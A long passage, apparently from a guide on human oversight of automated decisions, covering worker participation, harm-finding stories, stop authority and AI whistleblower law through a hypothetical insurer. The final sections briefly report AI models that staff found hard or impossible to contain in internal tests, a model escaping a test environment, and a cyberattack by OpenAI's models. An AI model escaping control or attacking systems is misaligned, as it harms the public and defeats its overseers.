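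That second trial is the most persuasive part of the study because it compares the pressers with themselves. But five of the original 18 were missing from it, including the three who had left, so the angriest workers may have gone. The comparison between groups is weaker because pressers and folders did different jobs, and the pressers already had a reputation for limiting their output and turning on a colleague who produced too much.

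The groups also received different explanations. Managers showed the participating workers two garments and told them that one had sold in 1946 for twice as much as the other did in 1947. This vivid demonstration may account for some of the effect. Desmond and Wilson doubt that it was fair, since American consumer prices rose by 17% between June 1946 and March 1947, though the price of one kind of pyjama could still have fallen.

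The workers had recently gained a union to negotiate their piece rates. William Gomberg, a union official, later said that the union did not know about the experiment. Alfred Marrow, who ran the company, thought this unlikely but agreed that no one had announced the experiment. A draft of the 1948 paper mentioned a strong union, but the published version mentions the union only once, in connection with a seniority dispute.

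Later replications at other Harwood factories and in Norway, with the unions informed, were less successful. French had also struggled to repeat an earlier Harwood experiment in which groups set their own production targets. He blamed his lack of skill as a democratic leader and said his results improved with practice. He may have been right, but one could explain away almost any failed replication like this.

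Involving people in a change they would otherwise resent therefore looks sensible but unproven. Even a flawless version of the experiment would provide little evidence about oversight, because it measured output, and pressing more pyjamas is closer to what the insurer's old bonus rewarded than to reading a difficult file.

### Real influence and consultation after the decision

The Harwood workers could help decide how to do their new jobs but not whether the jobs should change. Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen (2017), in *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research*, call this "involvement", a management tool that gives employees some influence within limits managers set. They reserve "participation" for co-determination, where employees share in the decision, including its goals. They accept that business projects will always contain some involvement as well.

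By that strict standard, the insurer's reviewers should not participate in some decisions, such as whether the company pays valid claims, because the customers who would lose from a bad vote have no vote themselves. But the reviewers should know which decisions they can influence, and managers are often vague about this.

Staff who start with limited influence can gain more. Before the 1947 experiment, Harwood's managers had agreed to a committee of workers and managers on condition that it did not discuss wages or hours. The committee began with minor matters. One of the workers' first requests was for a daily minute of silent prayer for people in the armed forces, and management eventually allowed five minutes once a week. Managers later consulted the committee about wages, overtime and holidays.

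Staff have little influence when they are consulted after the decision. If the insurer has already paid for a reason field with twelve compulsory boxes and then invites reviewers to "help shape" it, they will soon discover that they can change only minor details, such as the colour. Before consulting staff, a manager should be able to name something that would change if they objected, and a person who will answer each proposal by a set date. If neither exists, it is more honest to announce the decision, explain it and take questions.

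### Eight developers and 14 legal requirements

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found some room for discussion in the EU AI Act. Until their workshop in November 2025, Jarvers had done most of the startup's governance work alone, translating legal requirements for colleagues who were busy with other tasks. The workshop used 14 requirements from the parts of the Act that concern developers, covering technical documentation, data governance, risk management, transparency, performance evaluation, and human oversight and monitoring.

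The company's leaders allowed 90 minutes for the workshop, the most they thought they could spare. Jarvers scheduled it within a two-day strategy meeting already in the calendar. Eight people attended: three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner. After a short presentation, they split into three groups with a mix of knowledge and seniority, and each group took two of the six subjects. The groups were to spend 20 minutes recording what the team already did and 20 proposing ways to meet each requirement.

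For the last 20 minutes, everyone placed the proposals on a grid of impact against effort, discussing each one until they agreed on its position. An outside researcher helped run the session and took notes. Afterwards, Jarvers and the chief technology officer turned the results into a 12-month plan, and the actions went into the same task list as the developers' other work.

The requirements followed three patterns:

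- **Compliance serves quality.** The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and the developers already wanted logs so that they could trace errors customers reported. Two of them installed a logging tool in about 32 hours of work.
- **Practice already complies.** The Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The startup's chatbot already did so through its name, its icon and an opening message. Checking and recording this took about two hours.
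- **The requirement seems useless.** Drawing diagrams of the system for the technical documentation took about eight hours, and the developers rated their value beyond compliance as "negligible".

Legal uncertainty made some requirements seem more pointless. The Act promises small companies a simplified form of technical documentation, but the European Commission had not released the template 20 months after the Act was enacted. The startup might have to redo anything it wrote in the meantime.

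The developers preferred requirements that helped users or themselves. They favored human oversight, which had high impact for little effort, partly because the product already let users review the AI's work.

The question is a good one, but the developers' answer was incomplete. Auditors read documentation on behalf of people who cannot inspect the system themselves. At the insurer, the audit protects customers whose valid claims the system refused. Reviewers may care more about the audit if they see one of those customers' files.

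The logging example also shows that a shared interest has limits. For certain high-risk systems, the Act requires a record of who verified a result. The startup's logs identify the client organisation but not the individual user. That is enough for finding bugs, and the startup's products are not high-risk. The insurer, however, would need to know which reviewer approved a refusal.

After the workshop, one participant said that governance seemed "less like a necessary evil". Four of the eight participants wanted developers and the governance officer to decide and implement requirements together. But seven of the eight still agreed that governance competes with product improvements for limited time and resources. Discussing the requirements in the workshop took 12 hours of the participants' time, and the three actions described above took 42.

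Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos concede that any compliance consultant might have recommended the same measures. If the workshop helped, it was probably by letting the developers find the reasons for themselves. But the evidence that it helped is weak. The study covered one small startup whose leaders had chosen to prepare early. Participants put their names on the survey and completed it before leaving the room, for a colleague whose job was governance. The researchers followed the results for only eight weeks.

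### Surprising stories for people who see no problem

A workshop needs participants with something to contribute. The data scientists whom Nahar and colleagues observed had plenty of help but still said their project raised no concerns. If their employer had asked them to improve the template, they would probably have made it shorter.

The researchers therefore tried to change what such people notice. They used a language model to write "sticky stories", short, concrete accounts of severe and surprising harm that the reader's own product could cause. In one example, maintenance software in an office building postpones repairs to a lift because hardly anyone uses it. A disabled employee, the only person who depends on the lift, is then trapped inside for hours.

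The program starts from a description of the product. It lists types of harm and people who might suffer them, including people developers tend to overlook, and drafts a story for each combination. Then it rewrites the drafts to make them less predictable, samples from the most unusual ones, adds detail and keeps the two most severe.

To test the stories, Nahar and colleagues recruited practitioners through advertisements about evaluating machine-learning models, because advertising a study on responsible AI would have attracted people who already cared about it. Five of the 29 participants whose results they analysed were still champions of responsible AI. Each participant searched for possible harms in their own project twice, with a different fairness goal each time. They saw no stories during the first search. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned them either two sticky stories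 or two ordinary ones of similar length that the model had written from a simple prompt.

| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first search, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second search, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the second search | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in the second search | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| New subcategories of harm in the second search | 0.5 | 1.9 |

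People with sticky stories spent twice as long on the second search and found more than four times as many new categories of harm. The paper's introduction says "10 times more" time, but the averages do not support that. The effects were still very large. The type of story accounted for about half of the variation in new categories left after allowing for the other factors the researchers measured (partial eta squared of 0.49). The figure for the relative increase in time was 0.60, but it somewhat overstates the effect because the group with sticky stories happened to be quicker on the first search. Small studies that find an effect also tend to exaggerate its size.

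The measures also have weaknesses. The recorded time includes reading the stories, and participants could ask for more of them; one spent 31 minutes working through five. The researchers drew the types of harm in the sticky stories partly from the classification they also used to count new categories, so a participant could score well by repeating something they had just read. However, the researchers saw people try to copy a story as their answer only in the group with ordinary stories.

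Recordings of participants thinking aloud suggest that some changed their minds. One, who worked on code generation, did not believe in responsible AI and spent two minutes on the first search without listing any harms. This participant called the sticky stories "very implausible" but then conceded that such a tool could become too closely fitted to English. The champions searched about equally well with either kind of story, presumably because they needed no persuading.

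It is unknown whether the effect lasts. Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as stricter checks on data labels, while the three who had read ordinary ones reported little. People who had made changes were probably more likely to reply, and nobody verified their accounts. Sticky stories may also work less well with repetition, because the surprise wears off.

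#### Whether invented stories inform or manipulate

Nahar and colleagues objected to nudges and games partly because they did not want to trick people into paying attention. Their own stories are defensible because someone who says "no concerns" without thinking has not weighed the evidence, and a story that makes them think helps their judgement. The story can be imaginary and still be useful, like the fire in a fire drill.

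However, the program deliberately picks unusual and severe stories, and people tend to overestimate the likelihood of things they can vividly imagine. A developer who has just read about a trapped employee may look for catastrophes and overlook a dull error that affects 30 people a day. In a separate test, a language model rated 89% of the sticky stories as relevant, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones, and the researchers admit some were "overly dramatic".

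A story can also make overseers too suspicious. The insurer's system refers 300 claims each day and has decided 273 of them correctly. If a heartbreaking story led reviewers to reverse 4% of those correct decisions, they would make 11 new mistakes a day, as many as they now correct.

One way to tell whether a story informs or manipulates people is to ask whether it would still persuade them if they knew that it was invented, why managers chose it and how likely the harm is. A story that works only because people believe it happened, or think such events are common, manipulates them. The two garments at Harwood are a borderline case because the workers could not easily check what the prices meant.

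The insurer's audit turns up dozens of real errors, so it has little need for invented stories. It can share these cases with the names removed and tell reviewers how often each kind of error occurs. An invented story is more useful for a harm that nobody has looked for yet. The insurer should label the story as invented and base it on something reviewers can check, such as the system treating a missing doctor's letter as proof that the customer was never ill. Reviewers can then search last quarter's files to see whether this has happened.

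### Checklists, champions and training

People soon forget even a good story, so they need something in their daily work to remind them what to look for. Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist* project points to the success of checklists in aviation and medicine, but warns that people may misuse or ignore one that does not meet their needs.

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with the people who would use it, 48 of them according to a summary by the Inclusive Design Research Centre. They concluded that a checklist could turn improvised checks into a regular process and strengthen the position of individual advocates, who would no longer be raising fairness on their own authority. They also noted that organisational culture may affect whether a checklist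 works. A design study can show what practitioners want, but not whether the checklist makes their systems fairer.

A checklist written to suit every product may be too vague to help with any of them. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, addresses this by studying how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist to their own work. But a team that dislikes scrutiny can adapt a checklist by deleting the awkward questions. The insurer could let reviewers add and reword items freely but require the head of compliance to approve any deletion.

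The wording of checklist questions also matters. Many items on a pilot's checklist are plainly true or false, but "Is this decision fair?" is a matter of judgement, and a tired reviewer will tick it. A better question is "Does the refusal rely on a clause that is in this customer's policy?", because someone else can check the answer.

In a champion network, a member of each team promotes responsible AI, reminds colleagues about it, answers questions and passes problems on. Deng and colleagues found that early work on responsible AI often depended on self-appointed advocates, and that some fairness checks began as informal conversations. Studies since 2023 describe more formal roles and routines. The work can still be thankless. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos cite earlier research in which people who translated between specialists and other teams described frustration and burnout.

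Champions therefore need time. If the insurer gave two reviewers two hours a week each, together they would handle about 12 fewer files a week, at 20 minutes a file. If it gave them no time, it would be asking its most conscientious reviewers to do unpaid extra work. It should choose people whom colleagues already consult, because enthusiasts may talk mostly to each other. Other reviewers may also decide that errors are now the champions' responsibility. It is still unclear how much champions improve anyone else's checking.

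Training is for people who are willing but lack the skill. Deng and colleagues distinguish between whether people are aware of responsible AI, whether they know how to act on it, and how much they value it compared with speed or accuracy. A course can easily raise awareness without changing the other two.

The insurer's reviewers mainly lack practice with feedback. A reviewer who handles 24 files a day sees about two errors and rarely learns about the ones they missed. In a two-hour class, reviewers could work through six files, but six ordinary files would contain only about half an error on average. The trainer should choose three files with known errors and three without, and reveal the answer after each one. The trainer should also remind reviewers that only about 9% of referred files contain an error, because otherwise they may go back to work expecting to reverse half of what they read.

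### Works councils

A works council is harder for managers to ignore than a workshop or a champion network, which they can cancel whenever they get busy. Employees elect the council to represent them to their employer, and in some countries it has legal rights. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, a company with a works council generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Since 2021 the law has also made it easier for a council to bring in an expert when it has to assess AI.

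This is much closer to what Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen mean by participation, since the council can hold out for different terms. It may also influence attitudes. Deng and colleagues describe a study of German practitioners which found that the tradition of works councils had helped to establish ethical frameworks in companies, but interviews cannot separate the councils' influence from other features of German working life.

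If the insurer's reviewers worked in Germany, their works council would probably have a say in both the claims system and the insurer's audit, because the system records how quickly reviewers work and how often they disagree with it, and the audit measures their performance. The council might reasonably oppose ranking individual reviewers by how many errors they correct, because the ranking would mostly reflect luck. It might also oppose any record of who approved which refusal, but customers need that record.

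A works council represents employees, not the customers whom oversight protects. The insurer should involve the council before buying or building a system and explain which records the insurer needs to protect customers. Limiting who can see the records and banning their use for any other purpose might satisfy both sides. Where employees lack works council rights, a company can still sign an agreement with a union or an elected staff group.

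### A 90-minute session for the insurer's reviewers

The insurer can adapt the startup's workshop for its ten reviewers. The best time is around day 25 of its 90-day plan, after the head of compliance has re-examined recent files and before anyone has built the new reason field. Someone from outside the claims department should run the session. The claims manager should not attend, because few reviewers will criticise a quota in front of the person who enforces it. A complaints handler should attend to speak for customers.

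The chief operating officer decides beforehand what the reviewers may change.

| Matter | What the reviewers may do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and layout of the reason field | Decide | They will use it for every file |
| Known errors on the checklist | Add and reword items, but not delete them alone | They see the errors, but a deletion could hide one |
| Order of documents on the screen | Propose | The developers have to build it |
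| Daily quota | Propose | The chief operating officer has to pay for any extra posts |
| Whether to record a reason | Nothing | Auditors need it to check how people examined a file |
| Whether compliance audits their files | Nothing | Nobody should be the only judge of their own work |
| The board's limit on wrong decisions | Nothing | It protects customers, who have no vote here |

The session then runs as follows:

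1. **Minutes 0–10:** The chief operating officer explains what is open, what is not and why, and then leaves.
2. **Minutes 10–30:** The reviewers read extracts from three real files in which someone missed an error, and discuss what made it easy to miss.
3. **Minutes 30–50:** In three groups, they list what they do with a file and where the time goes.
4. **Minutes 50–65:** Each group writes down its proposals.
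5. **Minutes 65–80:** Everyone ranks the proposals by impact and effort.
6. **Minutes 80–90:** The chief operating officer returns, accepts what is easy to accept and promises an answer to the rest within two weeks.

For this ranking, "impact" should mean extra errors corrected, so that the reviewers do not just favour proposals that make their own work easier. "Effort" can mean staff time across the 300 referred files. Suppose the reviewers produce the four proposals below. The estimates assume that the first would raise the chance of noticing an error from 0.7 to 0.8, and the second would raise it to 0.75.

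| Proposal | Time per file | Staff time per day | Extra errors corrected per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record your own view before seeing the system's answer | 1 minute more | 5 hours more | 1.6 |
| Show five known errors beside the file | 20 seconds more | 1 hour 40 minutes more | 0.8 |
| Put the medical report at the top of the file | 1 minute less | 5 hours less | 0 |
| Write at least 100 words for every decision | 3 minutes more | 15 hours more | 0 |

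Moving the medical report corrects no errors by itself, but it frees as much time as recording an independent view would take. The reviewers should therefore look for useful combinations of proposals as well as ranking each one separately. They would surely reject the 100-word rule, and rightly. They might also rank a short written reason near the bottom, as the startup's developers did with documentation, because it helps auditors more than reviewers, so the insurer does not put that proposal to a vote.

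The session takes 15 hours of reviewers' time, enough to review about 56 files at the current 16 minutes each, so the insurer has to borrow claims handlers for the afternoon or accept a small backlog. Within two weeks, the chief operating officer should publish every proposal with an answer and a reason. If every answer is no, the reviewers will have little reason to prepare for the next session.

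All ten reviewers attend, including the five who will serve as the comparison group in the trial. Any benefit from the session should therefore raise both groups' results, so the trial will not detect it. To find out whether the session helped, the insurer would have to compare its audits from before and after it, and allow for whatever else had changed.

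## Protect people who object, stop a system or report a concern

The claims manager stays out of the insurer's 90-minute session but is present on all other working days. A reviewer who believes in oversight and notices an error may still decide not to mention it that week because the timing seems bad. The insurer's original figures assumed that reviewers act on 80% of the errors they notice, which leaves about three errors a day that a reviewer notices but doesn't act on.

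### Why people who accept oversight stay silent

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed a small sample of 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. About 85% recalled feeling unable, at least once, to raise a concern with a superior. Their most common fear was being seen as a complainer or troublemaker. About a quarter thought that speaking up would change nothing, slightly fewer expected punishment, and about a fifth did not want to get someone else into trouble.

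They also need different remedies. A promise of protection may reassure a reviewer who fears losing a promotion, but it does nothing for one whose manager overturned their last five corrections. That reviewer has learned that objecting doesn't work and will change their mind only when a correction stands. Loyalty is harder to deal with, because it is usually a virtue. A reviewer may like the developer who would get the blame, or know that suspending the system would leave colleagues with a backlog. It helps if the company treats errors as faults in the process and lends the team extra people whenever the team halts the system.

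Reviewers also have little personal incentive to speak up, because they face the awkwardness immediately, while the benefit goes to a customer they will never meet.

### Psychological safety and the hospital puzzle

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a superior, without being humiliated or punished. Amy Edmondson, who made the idea well known, came to it through an unexpected result in a study of medication errors that she joined in the early 1990s. Investigators tracked errors in eight hospital units for six months, and Edmondson surveyed the staff about leadership and teamwork. The better teams had higher rates of detected errors, although she had expected them to make fewer errors.

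Edmondson suspected that the better teams were more willing to discuss their mistakes. She had a research assistant observe the units and interview staff without knowing the error rates or the survey results. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors. In the least open units, nurses expected blame and kept quiet. She published the findings in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996).

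Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and reports 16, while another makes 40 and reports 8. Judging by the reports, the first unit looks twice as dangerous, even though it makes half as many errors. Something like this probably happened in the hospitals, though there were only eight units and nobody knew how many errors had gone undetected.

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson studied 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for feedback, seek help and discuss errors, and outsiders rated teams that did these things as performing better. Edmondson measured everything at about the same time, so success may also have made some teams feel safe.

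If the insurer protects its reviewers properly, the number of problems they report should therefore rise at first. A board that treats this as bad news will soon get fewer reports. The insurer can check whether errors or only reports have increased, because its quarterly audit measures errors independently of reports. If reports double while the audited error rate stays the same, reviewers have probably become more open. However, psychological safety does not make reviewers look for errors, and a team that feels safe will still miss them if it has too many files.

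### What makes stop authority usable

#### The cord at Toyota

Workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord, or in some plants press a button, when they see a problem. The line usually keeps moving at first, while a sign lights up, a tune plays and a team leader comes to help. If they solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that section, the team leader cancels the alarm and the line keeps moving. If they don't, the line stops automatically.

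With this design, workers need little courage to pull the cord, because they are calling for help rather than accusing anyone. Help comes within seconds, so pulling it is clearly worthwhile. The line also stops by default, so nobody has to argue for stopping it while a supervisor worries about output.

The best-known test came in 1984, when Toyota and General Motors (GM) reopened a failed GM factory in Fremont, California, and rehired much of its workforce. Adler (1993), in *Time-and-Motion Regained*, reports that within about two years the factory's quality nearly matched that of a Toyota plant in Japan. The same people had worked badly under the old management, so their character was evidently not the problem. But the factory also changed its training, supervision, job design and union relations, and it laid nobody off when sales fell in 1988, so the cord's contribution is unknown. GM struggled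 to reproduce the results elsewhere.

#### Challenging the captain

In March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The flight engineer on one of them had asked whether the other aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain said it was and continued the take-off. The following year a United Airlines plane ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, while the captain concentrated on a landing gear problem. Ten people died. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel but had not pressed the point.

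Airlines responded with crew resource management, which trains captains to invite challenges and junior crew to make them. Crews use simulators to practise set steps for escalating a concern. Under the two-challenge rule, for example, a pilot who gets no adequate response to two warnings takes control. The rule makes this less insulting to the captain, because the junior pilot is following a procedure they have both practised.

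*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of this training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators, but the review could not establish whether it made flying safer, because accidents are too rare and aircraft improved over the same period. Crews can still stay silent after training. *Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012) surveyed more than 1,700 crew members at a European airline, who said they had spoken up in only about half of the situations where they thought it necessary.

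The insurer can copy the quick help, the default stop and the rehearsal, but it should not expect them to work as well. A loose bolt or a low fuel reading is visible, while a wrong refusal looks like any other refusal. A captain also has a personal reason to heed the first officer's warning, because both would die in a crash, but the sales director loses nothing when the system refuses a valid claim.

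### A false alarm at the insurer

The head of compliance can already suspend automated decisions in a class of claims. Reviewers need a smaller power that works like the first pull of Toyota's cord. For example, any reviewer could hold all unsent refusal letters in one class for two hours, and the hold would automatically summon the head of compliance or a deputy.

At 10:20 on a Thursday, a reviewer opens her third disability refusal in a row citing "no medical evidence". All three files contain a doctor's letter. She puts that class of decisions on hold. By 10:35 the head of compliance has looked at the files, cannot rule out a fault and suspends automated decisions on disability claims. Four experienced handlers each re-decide five recent refusals without seeing the system's answers, which takes 80 minutes. Their decisions match the system's in all 20 cases.

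The doctors' letters turn out to cover months before each claim period. The system was right, but its message should have read "no medical evidence for this period". At 12:50 the chief operating officer, who decides on restarts, switches the class back on. About 16 claims have waited a few hours.

Finding no errors in 20 files does not prove that the system handles these claims well. If one refusal in ten were wrong, a sample of 20 would still contain no errors about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The sample is good enough here because the handlers also found out why the three files had looked wrong.

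The halt took about eight hours of staff time, including the handlers' 5 hours 20 minutes. At £40 an hour, that is £320. Suppose a real fault had caused five customers' claims to be wrongly refused each day until the audit found it 30 working days later. At £1,000 a claim, those customers would have lost £150,000.

£320 ÷ £150,000 ≈ 0.002

On these figures, halting is worthwhile even if only one alarm in about 470 is real. The calculation leaves out the harm of delaying valid payments, which matters to someone who needs the money for rent. If each of the ten reviewers raised one false alarm a week, handling them would take 80 hours of staff time a week, the work of two full-time people. The insurer should then look for what keeps misleading the reviewers, such as the message in this case, before making holds harder to use.

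That afternoon the claims manager visits the reviewer, explains what the letters covered and thanks her for the hold. He reduces her quota to account for the lost time. He leaves the delayed claims out of the backlog figure, because her hold could otherwise cost the team its bonus for prompt service. The next morning he tells the team that the developers are changing the message. If he had joked about hoping for a quieter Friday, the other nine reviewers would have understood that he didn't want more holds.

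A reviewer who raises many false alarms needs private coaching, as does one who misses many errors. Discipline should be reserved for people who raise an alarm they know is false.

### A channel for concerns that a stop cannot settle

A two-hour hold cannot resolve some concerns. A reviewer may think that the quota makes careful review impossible, or that the claims manager is hiding errors from the audit. Reviewers need a way to report such concerns to someone other than the manager.

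The insurer could let people take a concern to the claims manager, the head of compliance, or an outside firm that reports to the chair of the board's risk committee. People can then avoid anyone involved in the problem. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually known as the Whistleblower Directive, allows a third party to run an employer's reporting channel and requires an impartial person or department to follow up reports.

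Anonymity encourages people to report, but it is hard to preserve in a team of ten. If a report describes a file that only two people have handled, the manager has an even chance of guessing who wrote it. The insurer should therefore offer confidential reporting too, where only one named person knows who made the report. Anonymous reports are also harder to investigate, because investigators often have questions for the person who made them. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* deals with this through a secure inbox where people can answer questions without giving their names.

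Replying by a set deadline shows people that someone has read their report. The directive gives employers seven days to acknowledge a report and up to three more months to give feedback. That is reasonable for a fraud inquiry but far too slow for a fault in an automated system. A fault that wrongly refuses five customers each working day could affect about 315 in three months, or about 63 working days, before the reviewer heard back. The insurer could acknowledge each report within one working day, decide within two whether customers need a temporary safeguard, and explain its findings within 30 days. If it decides to do nothing, it should say why.

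Retaliation is difficult to prove because employers rarely admit to it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and neither can most of the colleagues who are deciding whether to raise objections of their own.

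The insurer can reduce this doubt by checking employment decisions before they take effect. For a year after someone reports a concern or halts a system, anyone who wants to dismiss them, cut their pay or lower their appraisal should first have to convince someone outside the department that the decision would have been the same otherwise. The chair of the risk committee should check decisions about the head of compliance, who will annoy powerful colleagues. These checks cannot protect someone who reports anonymously, and they should not shield a careless reviewer from discipline. They also miss small slights, such as leaving someone out of meetings, so the outside person should talk to the person who reported the concern after three months and again after a year.

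### OpenAI's exit terms and the uses of confidentiality

A reporting channel is of little use if people have to give up the right to criticise the company when they leave. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he had nearly $2 million at stake. The press exposed these terms in May 2024, two months after OpenAI announced a whistleblower hotline.

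The company backed down and released former employees from the promise. It said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

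Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A laboratory that published an unrepaired security flaw, or details of how a model escaped its test environment, might help someone exploit the weakness. An insurer's reviewer should not post a customer's medical file online to prove that a refusal was wrong. Confidentiality can also support psychological safety, since people will speak less freely in a meeting if they expect their remarks to be published. The signatories of the 2024 letter themselves accepted that companies may protect trade secrets.

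These reasons justify protecting particular information, but not banning criticism, because a ban applies even to someone who reveals nothing secret. Nor do they justify keeping information from a regulator who is bound to protect it. The insurer's contracts could therefore list what staff must keep confidential, state that staff may always take a concern to the authorities, and omit any promise not to criticise.

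### What the law protects

#### California

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, partly addressed the complaint that dangerous conduct may be legal. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law, as published on FindLaw, forbids these developers from retaliating against a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. These protections do not cover disclosures to journalists.

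Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not automatically receive it. In court, employees must show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This helps employees in disputes like the one at OpenAI, where the company offers another explanation for its action.

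LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the law as a partial success. Any employee can safely report a breach of the law, including a developer's false statements about its own safety framework. But if a catastrophic risk involves no breach, the law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear which employees that includes. The risk must also threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An engineer who fears 40 deaths would therefore be protected only if they could report a legal violation.

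California's AI law does not protect contractors, although laboratories often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Amendments to the bill removed them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late changes weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million earns in about ten minutes. The threat of a lawsuit is a stronger deterrent, since an employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees.

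#### The United States Congress

No federal law protects private-sector workers specifically for warning about AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to go further, thought attaching the proposal to that bill gave it the best chance of a vote. It had not received one by late August.

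Other bills could strengthen or weaken these protections. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motive for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the September draft would override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, it might displace some of SB 53, so employees in California should check what is in force before relying on either law.

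#### The European Union

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, extends the Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The Directive's protection against retaliation applies automatically to these reports from 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People who work with providers of general-purpose AI models can also report directly to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises those providers. The office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

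The office now has more power to act on these reports. Since August, it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models and require them to withdraw a model, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report. The article also quotes Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of the July cyberattack by OpenAI's models from a company blog post. An insider's report might have reached the office sooner.

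These rules give less protection at an ordinary company. The directive requires private employers with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel, so an EU insurer with 1,200 staff needs one. But the AI Act's high-risk duties may never cover claims handling, so a reviewer who reports that nobody reads the files may not be reporting a breach of the Act. Data protection or financial services law might cover the concern. The insurer should promise in its own policy to protect anyone who honestly reports harm to customers, whether or not a law covers the report.

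### When staff want more oversight than leaders provide

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They warned that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. The statement had 1,134 signatories at its launch and later 1,171. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that it asked for the means to slow down later, not for a pause or slowdown now.

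Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond. Signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed takes little courage, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how safe these employees feel when they disagree with their leaders.

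The letter also leaves open what the companies should do in the meantime. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. OpenAI's pauses in August and September suggest that a company can stop some of its work on its own, at least briefly.

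By November, the disagreement inside the companies was sharper. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed their company's strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Employees and researchers feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

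The staff disagree on a remedy. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson also said that the company might slow down or hold back, even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that its new safety requirements could slow the pace of releases.

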